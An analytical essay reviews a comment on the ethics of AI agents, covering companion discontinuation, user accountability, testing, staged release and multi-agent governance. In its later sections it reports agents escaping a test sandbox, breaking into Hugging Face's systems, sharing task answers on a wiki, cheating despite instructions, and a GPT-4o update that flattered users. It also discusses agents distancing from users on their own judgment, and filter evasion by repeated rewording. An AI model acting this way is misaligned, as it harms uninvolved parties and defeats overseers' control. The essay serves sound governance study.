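In Ted Chiang's story "The Lifecycle of Software Objects" (2010), people raise childlike AI agents whose maker then goes out of business. The owners keep their agents, but the virtual world where the agents live falls out of use, and moving them to a new one costs more than the owners can afford. To avoid such outcomes, Gabriel and colleagues want developers to be clear about how long a system will last, to let users take their data elsewhere, and to accept a duty of care towards people who invest emotionally or financially in a companion.

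On 7 August 2025, the day the comment appeared in print, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users had come to treat GPT-4o as a friend, and they protested. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

The first withdrawal clearly failed the comment's test of being clear about an agent's lifespan. The second did better, although two weeks' notice is short for a relationship that may have lasted a year or more. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) proposes that people may feel they have lost a companion when an update changes several of the traits by which they recognise it. Data portability helped little in either withdrawal, because users could keep their old conversations but not the model that had those traits. Chiang's owners had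 a similar problem when they kept their agents but had nowhere for them to live.

The duty of care is harder to apply. OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a general assistant, but Manzini and colleagues apply their standards to any conversational assistant that people form relationships with. This seems right, because a third of the participants in the main trial by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

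Care for users can also be a reason to withdraw an update or restrict access. In April 2025, OpenAI had to undo an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse harmful ideas. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November, after a 14-year-old user's suicide and pressure from lawyers and regulators. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Disrupted Companionship* that some users found the loss of access highly distressing.

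Do and colleagues compared 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts in Reddit communities rose immediately after these disruptions. Several of these reactions were worse when a change damaged the relationship more, and when the company gave users less help with the transition. This supports a duty of care that includes practical help, such as continued access to an old version. The average rise probably overstates the harm of updates in general, because unless users lost access entirely, the researchers included a change only if users had visibly objected to it.

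California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026 but does not cover discontinuation, so an operator can still withdraw a companion without giving users notice, a data export or help. The law does require operators to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. These reminders resemble the pop-up warnings that Manzini and colleagues suggested.

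### Holding users to account

Keeling and Manzini soon co-wrote *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), which argues that a good relationship also places demands on the user. The paper starts from human friendship, in which friends object when someone drinks too much, treats them with contempt or abuses a waiter. An agent that tolerates everything might let users harm themselves or others, and might teach them to expect the same tolerance from people.

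Gabriel et al. want an agent's engagement to depend on how the user behaves. The agent could distance itself by becoming more neutral and less chatty, for example if the user is offensive or shows signs of unhealthy attachment. It could disengage by refusing a request, such as one for help with cheating in an exam. Or it could discourage the user by explaining what is wrong with a request, such as one for instructions on carrying out an acid attack. They think the response should be proportionate to the offence and should usually start mild.

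Refusing to help with an acid attack is uncontroversial, and the comment's rule against illegal acts already requires it. Distancing is riskier because, to a lonely user, it could feel like the cold update that De Freitas and colleagues described to their participants, which raised mourning from 8 to 51. Lange and colleagues suggest gentle transitions and brief explanations, which may help. But Gabriel and colleagues want users to control how intense a relationship becomes, and an agent that distances itself because it judges an attachment unhealthy takes over that control. Lange and colleagues take no position on which norms are correct or how to balance autonomy against paternalism, so a developer would have to settle both before building such an agent.

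The analogy with friendship is also incomplete, because friends can hold each other to account. Lange and colleagues deliberately set aside the accountability of developers, so their proposal makes users accountable to the agent but gives them no one in the conversation to hold to account.

### The power to rewrite a companion

Benjamin Lange turned to that omission in a paper of his own. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that the norms of personal relationships presuppose three conditions:

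1. Independence: what each party contributes comes from within the relationship and not from an outsider's specifications.
2. Non-control: no outsider can change at will how either party responds.
3. Non-substitutability: no outsider can replace or discontinue either party while the relationship formally continues.

A friendship meets all three conditions, as does a nanny's relationship with a child, since the parents can set her duties or dismiss her but cannot change her temperament. A relationship with an AI companion meets none of them, because the developer specifies the companion's character, can change it overnight, and can replace the underlying model while the chat history continues.

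Lange objects to developers who keep this power while designing a product that leads users to expect commitment, a safe place to confide and someone who will answer for how it treats them. He sees nothing wrong with novels, although their characters fail the same conditions. He argues first that people who deliberately encourage reliance take on obligations. For example, a financial adviser who has spent months winning a client's trust cannot excuse herself by saying she never formally promised anything. He then argues that creating a setting that keeps producing expectations it cannot meet is a further wrong, even if the developer never releases a harmful update. He calls the design "pro tanto" wrong, meaning there is a weighty reason against it that other reasons could outweigh.

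Lange describes three consequences. An AI companion expresses concern, although nobody in the conversation has committed to caring about the user. Someone outside the relationship controls how the companion responds when the user confides in it. If an update hurts the user, nobody inside the relationship can apologise.

Lange doesn't think that telling users about the arrangement solves the problem. In the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Roxane is won over by words that Cyrano secretly feeds to Christian. He argues that even if Roxane knew, she couldn't hold Christian answerable for words that weren't his, and speaking to Christian wouldn't reach Cyrano.

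The comment partly anticipates this argument. Like the 2024 report's four-party account, it recognises the developer as a separate party whose goals may differ from the user's. However, it treats this as a problem of trust, which a well-meaning developer could solve with clear notice, data export and proper care. Lange would object even to such a developer. He also wants advance notice, portable data and help with transitions, and he adds independent review of updates that affect established relationships and limits on making money from intimate disclosures. He accepts that these measures would reduce the problem but not remove it.

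He argues that because a companion's design produces users' expectations, those expectations are warranted even when users know that a company controls it. This is the weakest part of his argument, because a design can produce an expectation without justifying it. In *The fragility of AI companionship*, Zhang and Xie (2026) interviewed 25 people in close relationships with chatbots. They found uncertainty about platform control and unstable systems, and some people coped by adjusting their expectations. Someone who has learned not to count on permanence has a weaker claim to have been misled, although living with that uncertainty is itself a burden.

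The power to rewrite a companion is also useful, as when OpenAI undid an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. Lange's objection would not apply to a companion that runs on the user's own computer, under the user's control, but its developer could not repair it in the same way.

The comment's duty of clarity would address more of Lange's objection if it covered what an AI companion says as well as its terms of service. If a companion tells a user "I'll always be here for you", Lange thinks the developer should either keep that promise or design the companion not to make it.

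## The three proposed steps and what followed

*We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* ends by proposing three steps, with one paragraph on each. Developers should test agents in conditions closer to real use. People's ability to understand and control agents should keep up with what the agents can do. Developers and policymakers should prepare for a world in which millions of agents interact.

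### Testing agents in realistic conditions

A static benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. It is easy to run and makes models easy to compare, but its tasks stay the same whatever the model does. In real work, an agent's actions change what it has to do next. For example, if it cancels a phone contract before the new network confirms the switch, it has a different problem to solve. Gabriel and colleagues therefore want developers to watch agents in "safety sandboxes", or closed test environments, and to deliberately attack the agents through red-teaming. They also want long studies of users, like the chatbot trials described earlier.

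The idea comes from chapter 19 of the 2024 report, which distinguishes between what a model can do, what happens when a person uses it, and how it affects society. A benchmark could show how often the phone agent finds the cheapest contract, but not whether users notice a bad choice or whether prices rise for people who have no agent. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert, reports a similar complaint from participants at a 2025 Oxford symposium. The participants said that coding and question-answering scores show little about how well an agent handles messy work in a particular field, and that testers need expertise in that field.

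*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, is the most detailed survey of what developers publish about their agents. It covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025.

| What the developer had made public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, and not only on its underlying model | 4 |
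| No results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |

These figures measure disclosure, so some developers may have run tests without publishing them. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four companies responded substantively. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only agent with public information in all eight safety categories. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of the agent and no outside testing for Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which acts with very little supervision.

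A safety report on the underlying model is a poor substitute, because most companies in the index build their agents on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and then add tools, memory and permissions. A model that behaves well in conversation might still delete the wrong files once it has access to them. The model's developer can't foresee everything it will be used for, and companies selling agents built on it can't inspect its internals.

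More recent figures are a little better. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) analysed reports that 31 organisations had submitted under a voluntary international code for advanced AI. Of the 26 that build or use agents, 20 described ways of identifying risks specific to agents. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including its tools, its data and whatever it connects to. The organisations were reporting on themselves, and those that volunteer to report are probably more careful than most.

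### When the tests did the harm

Realistic testing carries a risk that the comment doesn't discuss. On 21 July 2026, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped from a controlled security test, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Import AI 472* (2026), Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote that researchers had found about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed only to read the web, but in June they had used the wiki to share answers to their task. OpenAI acknowledged the incident. Anthropic has also disclosed that agents left its test environments and hacked other systems.

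A sandbox is supposed to make dangerous behaviour safe to observe. But a more realistic sandbox must give an agent more of the tools and access that would let it do damage if containment fails. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. In the terms of the 2024 report's four-party account, research that served the developer harmed society before the product had any users.

Some of the causes were ordinary. Linford (2026), in *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents*, reports that a forensic reconstruction traced one escape to a misconfigured server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses difficult tasks that left agents with no safe way to stop. The comment proposes that agents check in with a person before high-stakes decisions. An agent in a test needs a similar option to stop and report that it can't finish, without a scoring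 penalty.

Legal consequences followed in October, when the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic its first enforcement requests under the EU's AI Act. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since August the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, as Linford (2026) reported in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*.

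The European case may depend on an exemption for research. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption puts this kind of testing outside the AI Act. If they are right, European law would regulate an agent more strictly once it is on sale than while its developer is testing whether it is dangerous. An exemption makes sense for experiments that stay inside the laboratory, but it is much harder to defend for one that ends up in another company's computers.

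### Releasing a model by degrees

As a second step, Gabriel and colleagues propose that people's capacity to "understand, explain and verify" what agents do should keep pace with the agents' abilities. At a minimum, they want permission systems that limit what an agent may do and for whom. They also want developers to release agents in stages, starting with trusted testers who look for weaknesses under real conditions.

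Anthropic came close to following this advice in 2026. In April it restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model's hacking ability had improved sharply. Selected organisations could use it to secure their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. By November it had made the arrangement more formal, offering the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable is generally available with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

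Passing a flagged request to a weaker model makes sense because a filter for rare misuse will mostly catch innocent people. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 100 of every million requests are malicious, and that the filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. Refusing all the flagged requests would make the product irritating, whereas a weaker model could still help with most of them.

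The same filter works less well against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past it, a person who tries 20 wordings of a request has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers therefore have to monitor accounts as well as single requests, and requiring people to apply for access helps because it attaches a name to the account.

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Mythos showed a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. On that estimate, models elsewhere might have caught up by around November, so restricting the release could only give defenders time to repair their software. That time is still valuable, and releasing the model to everyone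 at once would have given them none.

The case is weaker evidence for the rest of the second step. Anthropic controlled who used the model and for what, which requires little understanding of how the model works. Research on models' internal workings, which the comment presents as the main hope for such understanding, remains unfinished. Staged release also protects outsiders from bad users more than from the agent itself. For example, OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when the developer was the only user.

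### Agents that deal with one another

Gabriel and colleagues list several measures for the third step: technical standards that let agents work together, "regulatory agents" that monitor other agents, industry-wide incident reporting, and safety certification before deployment. The underlying worry, described in Chapter 14 of the 2024 report, is that assistants can each serve their own user well and still leave everyone worse off.

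Agent2Agent, or A2A, is one of the standards. Google introduced it in April 2025 and later handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that looks after shared software projects. If a user's agent wanted to buy a phone contract from a network's agent, the exchange would go roughly as follows:

1. The network's agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its skills, its web address and how to log in.
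2. The user's agent reads the card, proves its identity in the way the card requires, and sends a request. This opens a task.
3. The network's agent reports on the task's progress, asks for missing details if necessary, and sends back an offer or a confirmation.

Neither agent has to reveal its model, memory or tools, so rival companies can connect their agents without exposing trade secrets. But this also means that neither agent can inspect the other. A digital signature can prove who wrote an agent card, but not that the agent does what the card claims. A2A also doesn't settle whether the user really agreed to a 24-month contract, whether the network's agent is hiding a cheaper one, or who pays if something goes wrong.

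When Staufer and colleagues compiled their index, only six of the 30 agents supported A2A, all of them products for businesses. Twenty supported the Model Context Protocol, which connects an agent to tools and data. Many agents were also hard to recognise. Twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests so that a site could check where they came from. Monitoring and incident reporting will be difficult while websites can't tell an agent from a person.

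*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, including Gabriel, goes further into how a population of agents might work. It describes a "sandbox economy", a layer of markets in which agents trade with one another, and classifies such economies in two ways. They can emerge by accident or by design, and they can be more or less "permeable", meaning that money and shocks pass easily between them and the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading for an accidental and highly permeable one, in which a crash among agents would quickly reach people. They suggest several ways of steering it:

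- **Auctions.** Each user's agent gets an equal budget of virtual currency and bids for scarce resources. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who used an imaginary auction to define a fair division of goods.
- **Mission economies.** Markets reward agents for contributing to a shared goal.
- **Credentials.** Agents carry digital proof of who they act for and what they have done, so that others can decide whether to deal with them.
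- **Layered oversight.** Automated monitors watch the market and pass difficult cases up to people.

The auction would help with the earlier problem of agents that reserve several restaurant tables and cancel most of them. If every booking used up part of a fixed budget, an agent would have to spend some of that budget outbidding others for tables its user didn't want. But equal budgets would not produce equal results, because better agents would bid more cleverly. Diners without an agent would need a budget of their own and some way to spend it. If people could buy the virtual currency with real money, the rich would start with more of it, so a fair auction depends on keeping the virtual economy largely separate from the real one.

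Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, explain why good individual agents are not enough. In their example, 100 fishing boats receive a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on catch all the fish. Fewer boats may heed the next warning. Among people, reputation and law give some protection to those who hold back, but agents do not yet have comparable protections.

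An invented model shows how fast restraint could disappear. Agents that ignore a warning earn 1.2 per round, agents that obey it earn 1, and each type's share of the population grows in proportion to its earnings. The agents that ignore warnings would go from 10% of the population to more than half in 13 rounds. A fine could stop this, but it must be larger when fewer violations are caught. If monitors catch one violation in ten, the fine must exceed 2, ten times the extra profit of 0.2, to make violations unprofitable.

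Agents might do some of the monitoring themselves. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents in which 14% cheated despite instructions not to, and about a quarter of the group began auditing, boycotting or complaining. This is encouraging, but a monitor has to work every time, and nobody had designed these agents to be monitors. A regulatory agent could also easily have the same weaknesses as the agents it watches, because almost all the agents in the AI Agent Index run on one of three families of models.

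James Evans, who co-wrote the comment, has since taken a more optimistic view of large groups of agents. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect AI to develop socially, as earlier major transitions in evolution did, and reject the idea of a single superhuman mind. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) continue the argument in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute. They expect general intelligence to arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model, and they think much of this collective intelligence lies in the rules, procedures and feedback that connect the agents. Researchers from Google and Google DeepMind started the institute as a platform for ideas about advanced AI, and its essays are not Google's official view.

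If they are right, certifying agents one at a time would miss much of what matters, because the same agents could behave safely under one set of rules and dangerously under another. Neely (2026), a governance adviser, concludes in *Agent networks* that a named person has to own the whole system, not only the model inside it. This works within a company but not in an open market of agents, which nobody owns. Responsibility for the market falls to public institutions or to agreements between companies.

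The research is at an early stage. In June 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners offered up to $10 million for work on the safety of multi-agent systems (*Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). After the wiki incident, OpenAI said it was working on a framework for when and how to share incidents of misaligned AI.

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The alerts are close to what the comment asked for. The testing promise is weaker than certification because "where appropriate" lets a developer decide that a test isn't needed, whereas a developer must obtain a certificate before deploying an agent. The Paris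 Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. It is the agreement that most resembles the comment's third step, but the United States, China, Meta and Google did not sign it. Google employs three of the comment's writers.

### Is it a new ethics?

One objection to the comment is that the ethics it applies is not new, despite its title. Benefit, autonomy and care are familiar from medical ethics, and testing, staged permissions and incident reports are familiar from aviation. Philosophers have long discussed even the harms that appear only when many agents act at once. Derek Parfit, for example, discussed acts that each do imperceptible harm but together do great harm in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

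In the comment's defence, applying old principles to new circumstances can take a lot of work. Doctors respected their patients' wishes long before anyone worked out what consent should mean for a patient on a ventilator. Gabriel and his colleagues do some of this work when they point out that a relationship with an AI agent always includes a third party, the developer. Outside the title, they don't claim to offer a new moral theory.

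This defence is less successful for dealings between agents, where the comment proposes institutions but no standards of conduct. Suppose that a user would pay up to £20 a month for a phone contract and the network would accept £16. Many people would forgive a human customer who claimed that £17 was their limit, but it isn't obvious that the user's agent may do the same. The comment's rule against illegal acts probably permits the bluff, and an agent that never bluffs is easy to exploit. But if every agent bluffs, none can trust another's claims about price, and some mutually beneficial deals will fail. A new ethics for a world of agents should include answers to such questions.

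### Whether to build them at all

The other objection is that the comment discusses how to deploy autonomous agents but not whether to deploy them. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face had answered that question six months earlier in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They rank systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model controls which tools the program uses and when it continues. At the top, the model writes and runs new code without human constraints. They argue that the risks to people grow at each level and that developers should stop short of the top one. One of their examples is from 1980, when computers wrongly indicated a Soviet missile attack and people found the error by checking other warning systems.

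Much of the comment is compatible with a ban on fully autonomous agents. An agent that needs permission for important actions and checks in before high-stakes decisions is not fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' sense. A ban would also need much of what the comment recommends, because someone would have to test agents to determine whether they were fully autonomous. But commercial pressure favours more autonomy. Participants at the Oxford symposium observed that agents are useful largely because of their autonomy, and that requiring a human in the loop often defeats the purpose of using them. In the AI Agent Index, two of the five browser agents already gave users no way to intervene once a task had begun.

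The writers' ties to Google matter more for this objection than for the first. Google sells several of the agents in the index and created A2A, so it benefits if the debate is about how to manage agents. This is a reason to look closely at what the comment leaves out, though it doesn't make the three steps wrong. The most important omission is a test result that should lead a developer to abandon an agent. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest, since it publishes free software for building agents, but its researchers were arguing for a limit on what people build.

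Certification is the comment's best answer because a certifier can withhold approval. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, it set its own threshold and decided when a model of that class was ready for general use. The European Commission can now restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market, but developers don't need its approval to release one, so the Commission has to find a problem first, often with information that only the developer has.
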